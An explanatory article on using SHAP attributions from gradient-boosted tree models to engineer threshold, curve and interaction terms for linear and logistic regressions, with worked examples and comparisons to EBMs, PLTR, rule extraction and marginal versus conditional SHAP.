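# Using SHAP values from gradient-boosted trees to design features for linear and logistic models

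## The two models and the idea of passing information between them

Feature engineering with SHAP values uses one predictive model to improve the features of another. A feature is an input column, also called a predictor or explanatory variable. An analyst first fits a gradient-boosted tree model (the *boosted model*), which often predicts well on tabular data but consists of hundreds or thousands of small decision trees, too many for a person to read. SHAP divides each prediction among the features, which shows the analyst how the trees use each one. The analyst then uses these findings to create better features for a linear or logistic regression (the *simple model*), and puts that regression to use.

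### Linear and logistic regression

A linear regression predicts a number by adding up terms: a constant, plus each feature multiplied by its own coefficient. Sidebotham and Jones (2026), in *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 7*, a tutorial for anaesthetists, fit one to simulated data on 200 adults:

expected weight in kg = 0.04 + 0.43 × height in cm + 9.8 × (1 if male, 0 if female)

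The model predicts a weight of 84.7 kg for a man who is 174 cm tall and 74.9 kg for a woman of the same height. Each coefficient is the change in the prediction for one unit of its feature when the other features are held fixed, so it depends on which other features are in the model. If sex is the only feature, the coefficient for men rises to 12.7 kg, because it then includes the extra weight associated with men being taller on average.

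Many outcomes are yes or no: the borrower defaults, the patient dies. A sum of terms can come out at any size and a probability cannot, so logistic regression does its adding on another scale. If p is the probability of the event, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which can take any value. Take an imaginary lender with this model:

log-odds of default = −3 + 0.7 × missed payments in the past year

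A borrower with no missed payments has log-odds of −3, which means odds of 0.05 and a probability of 4.7%. One missed payment brings the log-odds to −2.3, the odds to 0.10 and the probability to 9.1%. Each further missed payment adds another 0.7 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^0.7, or about 2. This multiplier is the odds ratio. The probability rises by a different amount each time, about 4 percentage points for the first missed payment and about 17 for the fifth.

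*Binary Response Analysis Using Logistic Regression in Dentistry* includes a model of high blood sugar. A ten-year increase in age has a coefficient of 0.371, which gives an odds ratio of 1.449, and a family history of diabetes has a coefficient of 0.558, which gives an odds ratio of 1.747. Someone who is ten years older and also has the family history has odds about 2.5 times as high, the product of the two ratios.

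A model like this is appealing mainly because it fits on an index card. An auditor can check each coefficient against common sense and work out how changing one entry on the form would affect any applicant's result. Clinicians can round the coefficients to whole numbers to get a points score they can add up at the bedside. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." They observe that people often prefer linear models because they are easy to interpret, even where they are less accurate.

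Regulation also favours interpretable models. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) names medicine, fraud detection and credit scoring as fields that need them, and cites the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as a reason why developers may have to explain automated decisions to the people affected. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks, will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). Its duties for high-risk uses, which include scoring individuals' creditworthiness, now start on 2 December 2027. The delay leaves the requirements on risk management, data governance and human oversight unchanged, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). Neither law requires a regression, but a model whose terms are all visible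 is easier to document and defend.

### What the simple model leaves out

A linear or logistic model that gives a feature one coefficient applies the same slope across the feature's whole range. In the lender's model, the fifth missed payment raises the log-odds exactly as much as the first, regardless of the pattern in the data.

Suppose defaults are rare until a loan passes four times the borrower's income, and common beyond that. A straight line will be wrong on both sides of this threshold. The analyst can fix this by adding a column that holds 1 above the threshold and 0 below. If risk is high for the youngest and oldest borrowers and low in between, a squared term or a few joined line segments can fit this curve. If missed payments matter more for people with a short credit history, the two features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other, and the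 regression needs a column that holds their product. With these new columns, the model is still a regression that adds up coefficients times columns.

Making such columns is called feature engineering, which means turning raw data into inputs that help a model predict better. Analysts find many of these columns through knowledge of the field and others through plots and tests. Sidebotham and Jones notice that the lines relating weight to height are not quite parallel for men and women, so they try a product term. Its p-value is 0.12, and they leave it out because the simpler model fits about as well. This is easy with two features. With 30 features, there are 435 pairs to try, and every numeric feature could have a threshold anywhere along its range, so the analyst needs a way to narrow the search.

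### Gradient-boosted trees

A decision tree sends each row of data through a series of yes/no splits, such as "loan above four times income", until it reaches an end point, called a leaf. All rows in a leaf get the same prediction. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, showed how to use gradient boosting to build a strong model from many small trees. For a numeric outcome and squared error, the method starts by predicting the mean outcome for every row. It then repeatedly computes the residuals (outcomes minus current predictions), fits a small tree to them, and adds the tree's output to the current predictions.

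A four-row example shows how boosting reduces the residuals. The feature takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the outcomes are 10, 10, 20 and 24. Boosting starts by predicting the mean, 16, which leaves residuals of −6, −6, 4 and 8. The best single-split tree cuts between 2 and 3, adding −6 to the predictions on the left and +6 to those on the right. The predictions are now 10, 10, 22 and 22, and the residuals are 0, 0, −2 and 2. The next tree cuts between 3 and 4 and corrects part of the remaining error.

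The procedure finds the jump between 2 and 3 from the data, without having it specified in advance. It compares the possible splits and keeps the one that reduces error the most, so it places a split at the jump. It approximates a smooth curve with many small steps. Interactions come from depth, because a split lower down in a tree applies only to the rows that took that branch. For example, if a tree splits on credit history and then splits only the short histories on missed payments, missed payments affect the prediction only for people with short histories. Trees with one split each cannot capture interactions, however many trees there are, because their sum is a sum of functions of one feature at a time.

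In practice, boosted models use many trees, each making a small correction. *SHAPoint* (2025), which uses Shapley values to derive a points score from a boosted model, offers settings of 100 to 1,000 trees, 3 to 10 levels deep, with a step size between 0.01 and 0.3 that shrinks each tree's contribution. Much of this work runs on the software that Chen and Guestrin described in *XGBoost* (2016). Every team in the top ten of the 2015 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, used it. *Optimising instrument concepts with Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts boosting with random forests, which average trees grown independently, whereas boosting grows each tree to reduce the error left by the ones before.

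For a yes/no outcome, Friedman adds up the trees on the log-odds scale (half the log-odds, in his notation). This is convenient because a logistic regression for the same outcome adds up its terms on the same scale.

### From Shapley values to SHAP values

An analyst needs a rule for dividing credit among features to measure how one feature affects the predictions of a thousand trees. The economist and mathematician Lloyd Shapley found such a rule in the early 1950s, for games in which players earn more together than apart. Suppose Ana alone would earn 10 from a market stall, Ben alone 20, and the two together 50. If Ana comes first, she brings 10 and Ben adds 40. If Ben comes first, he brings 20 and Ana adds 30. Each person's Shapley value is their average contribution over both orders, so Ana gets 20 and Ben gets 30, which add up to the 50 they earn together.

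For M players the formula, as Aas and colleagues give it, is

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out player j, and v(S) is what the group S earns by itself. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S arrive before j. This is the only division with all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total, players who contribute equally get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and when two games are added together, each player's shares from the two games add too. Because a boosted model is a sum of trees, the last property lets an analyst compute the shares tree by tree and add them.

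SHAP applies this division to a single prediction. The features are the players, the prediction is the payout, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. A feature's SHAP value is its share of the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, which also supplied a fast algorithm for trees, use a small tree for the risk of a disease. The predicted risk is 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, and all four combinations are equally common, so the average is 20. For a patient with both symptoms there are 60 points to share out. Learning about the fever first raises the expected risk from 20 to 40, and learning about the cough takes it on to 80. The other order swaps the two contributions, so each symptom gets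 30. The same arithmetic covers the other patients:

| Fever | Cough | Predicted risk | SHAP value of fever | SHAP value of cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 80 | +30 | +30 |
| yes | no | 0 | +10 | −30 |
| no | yes | 0 | −30 | +10 |
| no | no | 0 | −10 | −10 |

In any row, the two SHAP values plus 20 equal the prediction. Lundberg and colleagues also described the patient with both symptoms to 34 people, recruited online and not selected for expertise, and asked how they would divide the 60 points between the symptoms. The even split was the most common answer.

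Each SHAP value describes a single prediction, so analysts summarise the values over many rows. One summary, used to rank features, is mean absolute SHAP, the average size of a feature's SHAP values, ignoring their signs. For fever it is (30 + 10 + 30 + 10)/4 = 20, and for cough it is also 20. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) uses it to rank features for a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost model, each on held-out data, which are rows not used to fit the models or choose their features. The same measure works for all three models because its definition uses only a model's outputs.

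A SHAP dependence plot shows detail that is lost in the average. Each row of data becomes a dot, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical. For fever, the dots above "yes" sit at 30 and 10, and those above "no" at −10 and −30. Patients with the same entry for fever land at different heights because fever's SHAP value also depends on cough, so an interaction appears as vertical spread. Lundberg and colleagues draw such a plot for systolic blood pressure, using a survival model of 7,000 trees fitted to 9,932 people in an American health survey. Blood pressure changes the prediction a lot only for the minority with high readings. Colouring the dots by age shows that a high reading adds more to the predicted risk of the young than of the old.

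Now suppose the model behind the plot were linear, with independent features. Learning feature j then moves the expected output by its coefficient times its distance from the mean, no matter which other features one already knows. Every ordering gives the same contribution, so the average over orderings is that contribution, and Aas and colleagues arrive at

φ_j = β_j × (x_j − E[x_j])

where β_j is the coefficient and E[x_j] the feature's mean. If the lender's borrowers miss half a payment on average, three missed payments earn a SHAP value of 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 in log-odds. The dependence plot is a straight line with a slope of 0.7 that crosses zero at one half, and it has no vertical spread at all.

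A bend, a step or a spread in the boosted model's SHAP plot is a candidate for a term that the simple model lacks, though the trees may have fitted noise. Correlation between features also makes the plot harder to interpret. The derivation in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) shows that when features are correlated, knowing one changes what to expect of the others, and credit shifts between them. Aas and colleagues warn that SHAP values computed as if the features were independent can be very wrong when they are not, even for a linear model.

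### The procedure

In outline, the analyst works through these steps:

1. Fit the simple model to the raw features and the boosted model to the same rows, and compare the two on held-out data. If the boosted model predicts no better, there is little to pass on.
2. Compute SHAP values for the boosted model.
3. Use mean absolute SHAP to help decide which features to keep, drop or rework.
4. Read the dependence plots and write the steps and curves as new columns.
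5. Look for pairs of features that interact, and add their products.
6. Refit the simple model on the new columns and test it on held-out data.

After that, the analyst can delete the boosted model. The analyst would have to keep it to compute inputs for new data if the linear or logistic model used the SHAP values themselves as inputs. Lundberg and colleagues use SHAP values in a similar way when they cluster 2,000 people from a census dataset by them, finding groups whose predicted incomes are high or low for similar reasons. This is useful for exploring data because it puts dollars, years and categories in a common unit.

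Using the SHAP values themselves as features defeats the purpose of a regression that people are supposed to read. The SHAP values of a row, plus the average, add up to the boosted model's own log-odds. A logistic regression on those values with every coefficient equal to 1 is therefore the boosted model, and with other coefficients it is a reweighted version. Scoring a new applicant would require running all the trees and then the SHAP computation, and the coefficient on "SHAP value of income" would multiply a number that no loan officer could check. By contrast, a column that holds 1 when the loan exceeds four times income can be computed from the loan and the income alone.

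## Deciding whether there is anything to gain

The analyst compares the regression with the boosted model on held-out data before computing any SHAP values, and sometimes the comparison shows that there is no reason to continue. If the relationships in the data are nearly linear, the SHAP plots will show straight lines plus noise, and the regression already fits those lines.

Boosting usually outperforms linear models on tabular data. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 51 datasets chosen by hand from more than a thousand. In a later leaderboard for its 38 classification datasets, printed in *TabAbax* (2026), the best linear entry has an average rank of 96 among 99 methods and wins 7% of its pairwise comparisons. But these rankings don't measure the size of the wins, and an automated pipeline fits the linear models, so no analyst has added threshold or product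 terms. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites older work by Hand, in which simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. It recommends starting with simple models and measuring what complex ones add.

### Making the comparison fair

Both models should use the same rows and the same train/test split, and both should be built carefully. For the regression, this means sensible coding of categories, logarithms for very skewed amounts, and a penalty on large coefficients if there are many features. For the boosted model, it means trying several tree depths and learning rates, and stopping when extra trees no longer improve predictions on rows set aside for that purpose.

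In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) compared models in this way on three medical datasets. They fitted each model on 64% of the rows (80% for the largest dataset), chose its settings on a second part and scored it on a third. They repeated the comparison over 100 random splits. Boosting beat the linear model on all three datasets.

Their set-up filled in missing values with the mean for the linear models but left them missing for the trees. If doctors order a blood test mainly for patients who look ill, whether the value is missing carries information, and only the trees can use it. An analyst who sees an advantage for boosting should first give the regression a column that holds 1 when the value is missing and 0 otherwise. This may remove part of the advantage without any SHAP plot.

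On small datasets, the result of a single split depends heavily on which rows are in the test set. Erickson and colleagues divide each dataset into three parts and test on each part in turn. They repeat this with new divisions, ten times for datasets with fewer than 2,500 rows and three times for larger ones.

The analyst also needs a margin of error for the gap. Scoring both models on the same test rows helps, because a hard batch of rows then lowers both scores. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, used a survey of 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda to predict who has a bank account. They compared a logistic regression with a hybrid of regression and boosting by resampling the 4,705 test rows 2,000 times. The hybrid's AUC was 0.015 higher, with a 95% interval from 0.011 to 0.020. Even a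 gap this small can therefore be clearly larger than sampling noise when the test set has several thousand rows. However, the interval doesn't include the variation from refitting the models on other data.

### Which measure to compare

AUC is a good measure for this test because it depends only on how a model orders the cases. Measures that also depend on the size of the probabilities can mislead. One example is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. In the bank-account data, it was 0.158 for the logistic regression and 0.085 for the finished hybrid, which can make it seem that the trees had found a great deal.

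Nearly all of the apparent gain came from distortion in the regression's probabilities, rather than from curves or interactions it had missed. Kanziga and colleagues had fitted the regression in a way that gave extra weight to the 14% of people with accounts, which distorts its probabilities. They then applied Platt scaling, a two-parameter correction that maps a model's scores onto realistic probabilities. This alone lowered the regression's Brier score to 0.088. Its AUC stayed at 0.854 because the correction does not change the order in which the model ranks people.

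How large a gap is worth pursuing depends on how the model will be used. According to Kanziga and colleagues, ensembles consistently gained 0.03 to 0.05 of AUC in credit scoring in a 2015 benchmark of 41 classifiers. That gain would matter to a bank with a million applicants, but a hospital ward choosing a points score might reasonably give it up to keep the score to four items.

### Using tree depth to find out what is missing

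The gap alone does not show what kind of term the regression lacks, so the analyst fits a third model, boosted trees with only one split each.

Such a model can learn curves but no interactions. For the lender from earlier, one tree might add 0.6 to the log-odds of default if the loan exceeds four times income, and a second tree might add 0.3 if it exceeds six times income. A loan above six times income then adds 0.9 in total, whatever the borrower's payment record.

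This gives two comparisons. The step from the regression to one-split boosting measures what curves and thresholds are worth, and the step from there to deeper trees measures what interactions are worth. The AUCs in this table are invented:

| | Regression | One-split boosting | Deeper boosting | Probably missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 | Mostly curves and thresholds |
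| Case B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.80 | Mostly interactions |
| Case C | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 | Very little |

In case A the total gap is 0.06, and one-split trees close 0.05 of it. The analyst should look for bends and steps in the dependence plots and add columns that encode them. Searching 435 pairs of features for interactions would not be worth a week's work, since only about 0.01 of the gap remains. In case B the total gap is the same, but the analyst should search for interactions instead, because adding a squared term for every feature would achieve almost nothing.

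Each version of the boosted model needs its own tuning, because each one-split tree contributes little and more of them are usually needed. If the analyst stops adding trees too early, the shortfall in performance will look like an interaction. Correlation can also mislead. When two features are nearly identical, their product behaves much like the square of either one, so one-split trees can fit part of an interaction as a curve. In case A, the final 0.01 might be noise, which the repeated splits should reveal. Comparing depths of two and three is also useful, because trees with two levels of splits can only combine features in pairs. If AUC is no higher at depth three than at depth two, product terms with three features are not needed.

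### What a missing curve does to the other coefficients

A small gap does not guarantee that the regression describes the data correctly. Lundberg and colleagues show this in a simulation where they knew the right answer.

They took the real measurements of 14,407 participants in an American health survey, 79 features in all, and replaced the real outcome with one calculated from age and body mass index (BMI) alone. With both features rescaled and BMI centred on its mean, the formula was

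log-odds = (1.265 × age + 0.0233) + (1 − w)(0.388 × BMI − 0.325) + w(1.714 × BMI² − 1)

The weight w sets the shape of the BMI effect. At w = 0 the effect is a straight line, and at w = 1 it is a U, with the lowest risk at the average BMI. Moving w from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 produced 11 datasets. A boosted model and a logistic regression with a lasso penalty were fitted to each dataset. The lasso penalty pushes the coefficients of unhelpful features to exactly zero.

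When the BMI effect was nearly linear, the regression predicted better than the boosted model, but past a certain amount of curvature the boosted model predicted better. Lundberg and colleagues also added up the absolute SHAP values of the 77 features that had no effect on the outcome. On all 11 datasets, the boosted model's SHAP values credited only age and BMI. The regression's SHAP values credited the irrelevant features more as the curvature increased, and this was already happening at moderate curvature.

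The regression could fit only a straight line to BMI, so it used other measurements as stand-ins for the curve. For example, a blood test might tend to come out high in both very thin and very heavy people. Such a test would have no effect on the simulated outcome, but a positive coefficient on it would reproduce part of the U-shaped effect of BMI. A reader of the coefficient table would then conclude that the test affects the outcome. These stand-ins made the regression slightly more accurate than a version with only age and BMI, and so narrowed the gap.

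Lundberg and colleagues argue that the boosted model is preferable even where the two predict equally well, because its account of the data is closer to the truth. Another remedy here is to add a single BMI² term to the regression. The formula is itself a logistic regression with that term, so the simple model could then match it exactly and would no longer need the stand-ins. This is the best argument for carrying information from the boosted model to the regression even when the accuracy gap is modest.

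The simulation made the task easier for boosting by training the models on exact probabilities rather than random yes/no outcomes, which left no noise for the trees to fit. With real outcomes, a boosted model will also attribute some importance to irrelevant features. Still, the result suggests a quick check to run alongside the gap test, which is to list the features that the regression relies on but the boosted model hardly uses. Each may be a proxy for a nonlinear effect of another feature.

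### Explainable boosting machines

An analyst who finds a gap does not have to close it by hand. Several methods produce a readable model directly, and the explainable boosting machine (EBM) is probably the best known. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released the first implementation. An EBM is a generalized additive model, which replaces each coefficient in a regression with a curve:

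g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

For a yes/no outcome, g is the log-odds, as in logistic regression. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) describes the training as boosting in which each small tree uses only one feature. The first tree uses the first feature, the next tree uses the second, and so on, starting again after the last feature. Training may take as many as ten thousand iterations, and the steps are so small that the order of the features hardly matters. The algorithm then adds together all the trees for each feature, and the sum is that feature's curve, which the software stores and can draw.

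This is close to the one-split boosting in the depth test, except that it trains on each feature in turn. If the numbers look like case A, an EBM would therefore capture most of the gap. For case B, a pairwise version adds terms f_jq(x_j, x_q) for chosen pairs of features. Each term is a surface, which the software shows as a heatmap.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test. It compared interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, 137 with a numeric outcome and 79 with a yes/no outcome, using four-fold cross-validation and tuning each method. For numeric outcomes, the methods ranked in a clear order, with EBMs and symbolic regression (an automated search for a formula) at the top. For yes/no outcomes, the methods' scores overlapped, the best method changed from dataset to dataset, and the properties of a dataset did not reliably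 predict which method would win. It is therefore reasonable to expect an EBM to beat a plain linear regression on a numeric outcome, but predicting a yes/no outcome such as loan default requires trying both an EBM and a logistic regression. On one large set of peer-to-peer loans, however, Schwartz and colleagues found EBMs at least as accurate as XGBoost.

*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes additive models of bike-rental demand that predict about equally well but have visibly different curves. A bump in an EBM's curve may vanish under other settings, so the analyst still has to decide which bends are real. Regression also has long-established formulas for the standard error of each coefficient, while the theory for EBMs is recent. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) develops it with modified boosting algorithms that take about as long to run as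 existing ones.

### Penalized logistic tree regression

Penalized logistic tree regression (PLTR) stays closer to the familiar scorecard. Dumitrescu, Hué and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning for Credit Scoring*, introduced it to give logistic regression the thresholds and interactions that trees find. It does not need a boosted model at all. The method builds its columns from very small trees:

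1. For every feature, fit a tree with one split, and make a column that holds 1 on one side of the split and 0 on the other.
2. For every pair of features, fit a tree with two splits, and make a column for the group that the second split picks out.
3. Put the original features and all the new columns into one logistic regression, with a penalty that removes most of them.

For the lender, the first step might produce "two or more missed payments". A two-split tree might then divide the remaining borrowers by loan size and produce "fewer than two missed payments and a loan above four times income". With 30 features, there are 30 single-feature columns and 435 two-feature columns, so the regression starts with 495 columns including the 30 original features.

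The penalty has to do a lot of work here. PLTR uses the adaptive lasso, which chooses the coefficients θ to minimise

−(log-likelihood) + λ Σ_v |θ_v| / |θ_v⁽⁰⁾|^ν

The θ_v⁽⁰⁾ are coefficients from a preliminary fit. The smaller a column's preliminary coefficient is in magnitude, the larger its penalty and the more likely it is to drop out. *GAM(L)A* (2022), which proposes a related method, describes using ridge regression (which shrinks coefficients without removing any) for the preliminary fit, setting ν = 1, and choosing λ by ten-fold cross-validation.

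In simulations and on four real credit datasets, Dumitrescu and colleagues found PLTR significantly more accurate than logistic regression and competitive with a random forest. Boosting is often harder to beat than a random forest, and on the peer-to-peer loans PLTR performed worse than both XGBoost and the EBM. One likely weakness is that PLTR gives each feature a single threshold of its own. This suits a jump in risk, but a U-shaped effect like that of BMI needs at least two thresholds or a squared term.

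### Short rule lists extracted from an ensemble

Another option is to keep only a small share of the boosted model's own splits. Every path through a tree is a rule, such as "ventilated in the first 24 hours and more than 16 diagnoses", and the ensemble's prediction is a weighted sum of these rules. A model of 500 trees, each six levels deep, contains 32,000 of them. RuleFit, an older method, uses the lasso to pick a subset but keeps each rule at its full length, and a rule with six conditions is hard to understand.

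*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) shortens and selects the rules in the same step. Its algorithm can end a rule at any point on the path through a tree. Given a fixed limit of, say, ten rules, it searches for the rules and weights that minimize squared error. The result is a linear regression whose columns are the rules.

The test used 25 datasets with numeric outcomes, five-fold cross-validation, and boosted trees three, five or seven levels deep. Performance was measured by R², the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains on held-out data. With only ten rules, the median loss of R² against the full ensemble was about 10%.

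Their case study predicts how long patients stay in intensive care, from 21,023 admissions and 217 features:

| Model | R² on held-out data |
|---|---|
| Lasso regression | 0.19 |
| Single decision tree | 0.21 |
| Boosted model, 1,000 trees | 0.32 |
| Ten extracted rules | 0.31 |

Ten rules recovered nearly the whole gap, which suggests that a regression may need only a few columns if they are the right ones. The lasso regression had no hand-built columns, so the table does not show how well an analyst with dependence plots could have done.

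Liu and colleagues print the rules as a scorecard, which adds 1.86 days to the prediction for a patient with more than 21 diagnoses and subtracts 0.85 days for one with seven or fewer. Each rule is easy to read, but the full set is harder because the number of diagnoses appears in four of the ten rules, each with a different cut-off, and two of those also involve ventilation. A reader has to check all four to see how one more diagnosis changes the prediction.

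### Adding a boosted correction to a regression

Kanziga and colleagues keep both models. Their hybrid fits a logistic scorecard, trains XGBoost on what the scorecard gets wrong, and adds a share of this correction to the predicted probability. The share is larger where the scorecard is unsure, meaning where its probability is near one half. They tested it on the bank-account survey and on 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, where the outcome is default in the following month:

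| AUC on held-out data | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, default | 0.719 | 0.775 | 0.776 |
| East Africa, bank account | 0.854 | 0.873 | 0.869 |

The hybrid does about as well as XGBoost on both. Before fitting the scorecard it starts from, Kanziga and colleagues sorted each numeric feature into bins and gave each bin its own value, so the regression could already follow any curve that only rises or only falls. Yet on the Taiwan data the scorecard trailed XGBoost by 0.056. It probably lacked interactions or curves that change direction, though a screening step had also removed its weakest features.

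A drawback of the hybrid is that it still needs the trees to make predictions. Kanziga and colleagues label a prediction "ML-driven" when the regression supplies less than 70% of it, by their measure. This was the case for 65% of the Taiwanese customers and 59% of the East African respondents. These shares are high partly because, when the scorecard gives someone a low probability such as 3%, even a small correction makes up a large share of the total. A lender would have more trouble explaining ML-driven decisions, and these were more common among rural respondents than urban ones, by 18 percentage points, and among people with at most primary education than those with secondary education, by 32 points.

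### Hand-built terms or a ready-made model

Hand-built terms make the most sense when the form of the final model is fixed in advance. A bank whose validation team approves coefficient tables, or a hospital ward that adds up points on paper, can easily add a new term but may have no use for a set of curves. A logistic regression with eight terms can be worked out on a calculator. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) with eight features produces eight plots that are easy to read, but few people would use them to compute a prediction by hand.

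The analyst also keeps control over each term. If a dependence plot shows a jump somewhere between 3.8 and 4.3 times income, an expert can set the threshold at four, which the lender's policy already uses as a cut-off, and can ignore a dip at 7.2 that nobody can explain. In the intensive-care scorecard, the algorithm chose the cut-offs, and one rule applies when the peak plateau pressure on the ventilator is at most 23.35, a value that may well seem arbitrary to a doctor.

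Fitting one of the other models directly saves a lot of work, especially with dozens of features. It is also easier to test, because a computer can repeat the whole of PLTR or an EBM inside every fold of a cross-validation, so the score accounts for every choice made in the fitting. An analyst who designs features from dependence plots cannot repeat the process independently in each fold, because they remember the plots they have already seen. An EBM will also follow a curve with several bends more closely than one squared term, and the analyst does not have to decide in advance where the bends are.

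Fitting an EBM is worthwhile even if the analyst plans to build the terms by hand. It can replace one-split boosting in the depth test, and its score is a realistic target for a regression without interactions. If six hand-built columns bring the regression's score within noise of the EBM's, the regression is the better model to hand over because it is shorter. If the regression still trails by 0.03 AUC after a week of work, the analyst should ask the people who will use the model whether they would accept the EBM's curves instead.

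## Computing the attributions and knowing what they measure

Computing SHAP values for a boosted model takes only a few lines of code, but the settings affect the values. An analyst who plans to turn the results into regression terms needs to know which version of SHAP the software computes and how its values relate to regression coefficients.

### How TreeSHAP works

The Shapley formula requires v(S), the model's expected output when only the features in S are known, for every possible set S. With M features there are 2^M sets, so 30 features require about a billion values for each row. TreeSHAP, an algorithm by Lundberg and colleagues, avoids computing each one separately by using the structure of the trees.

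To find v(S) for one tree, the algorithm starts at the root and works down. At a split on a feature in S, it follows the branch that matches the row. At a split on any other feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went that way. The earlier tree for disease risk splits on fever and then, for patients with a fever, on cough. If S contains only cough, and the patient has a cough, the algorithm follows both branches of the fever split, each with a weight of one half. The no-fever branch ends at 0 and the fever branch leads to 80, so v(S) is 40.

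Doing this a billion times would still be impractical, but most of the sets give the same result. Only the features on the path to a leaf affect whether a row reaches it. In a tree six levels deep, a path has at most six features, so the billion sets reduce to at most 2^6 = 64 cases per leaf. The algorithm doesn't have to list these cases either, because the weight in the Shapley formula depends only on the size of S. It goes down the tree once, keeping a running total for each set size, and then adds up the results over all the trees.

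For T trees with up to L leaves and depth D, this cuts the number of steps from the order of T·L·2^M to T·L·D². Lundberg and colleagues report explaining an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

### Marginal and conditional SHAP

The Shapley formula does not specify how to fill in an unknown feature. *Marginal SHAP* draws its value from background data, ignoring its relationship to the known features. *Conditional SHAP* draws it from the feature's distribution given the known features. For example, if all that is known about an applicant is that she is 20, marginal SHAP may combine her age with another borrower's 30-year credit history, while conditional SHAP uses only credit histories that 20-year-olds have.

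The two versions agree when the features are independent. To see how far apart they can be otherwise, suppose that x2 is an exact copy of x1, that both have a mean of zero, and that the model is 2·x1. The expected outputs are:

| Known features | v under marginal SHAP | v under conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 2·x1 | 2·x1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 2·x1 |
| Both | 2·x1 | 2·x1 |

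Marginal and conditional SHAP differ only when x2 alone is known. Marginal SHAP then draws x1 from the background data, where it averages zero, while conditional SHAP uses the exact value of x1 that x2 determines.

With marginal SHAP, x1 adds 2·x1 whether it comes before or after x2, so its SHAP value is 2·x1 and that of x2 is 0. With conditional SHAP, whichever feature comes first adds 2·x1 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a SHAP value of x1.

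Conditional SHAP values shift less credit between features when the correlation is weaker. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives an example using the model x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3, with standard normal features and the row (1, 1, 1). If the features are independent, the SHAP values are 1, 2 and 3. If x2 and x3 have a correlation of 0.8, the conditional values become 1, 2.4 and 2.6, while the marginal values stay at 1, 2 and 3.

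### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that marginal SHAP is the right version. They treat the numbers fed to the model, not the borrower's actual circumstances, as the causes of its output. Marginal SHAP measures an input's effect as an experiment would, by setting that input to a value and letting the others vary as they normally do. Their main objection to conditional SHAP is that it can credit a feature the model ignores, as it does with x2 above.

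Marginal SHAP has its own weakness because its averages include the model's outputs for combinations of feature values that never occur. No 20-year-old has a 30-year credit history, for example, and a boosted model's output for such a person depends on splits that no similar training row helped shape.

Marginal SHAP can also give different attributions for models that make identical predictions on real data. If x2 is a copy of x1, the models 2·x1, 2·x2 and x1 + x2 are an example. Marginal SHAP gives all the credit to x1 in the first model, all of it to x2 in the second, and half to each in the third. Conditional SHAP gives half to each in all three. The random seed or the order of the columns may determine which of these models a boosted model most resembles.

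Chen and colleagues think marginal SHAP, which is "true to the model", suits someone who wants to know how a particular model works, and conditional SHAP, which is "true to the data", suits someone using the model to learn which features carry information about the outcome.

"True to the Model or True to the Data?" supports its case for marginal SHAP with a logistic regression fitted to loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. Each applicant's features were ranked by SHAP value, and up to ten were then replaced with their means, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This was almost guaranteed, since a feature's marginal SHAP value in a linear model is exactly how much the log-odds fall when the feature moves to its mean. The example still shows why a rejected applicant would want marginal values. They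 give no credit to features the model ignores, and changing those features can't change the lender's decision.

For the opposite case, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP found more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP. An elastic net, a regression whose penalty tends to spread weight over correlated features, did about as well with marginal SHAP as the lasso did with conditional SHAP. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while preparing the conditional values took six hours.

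Conditional SHAP can also reveal proxies. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to data on 25,535 Americans, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional SHAP assigned credit to BMI, which was not in the model. A lender could use conditional SHAP to check whether a model relies on proxies for a prohibited characteristic, though simple correlations would often reveal them too.

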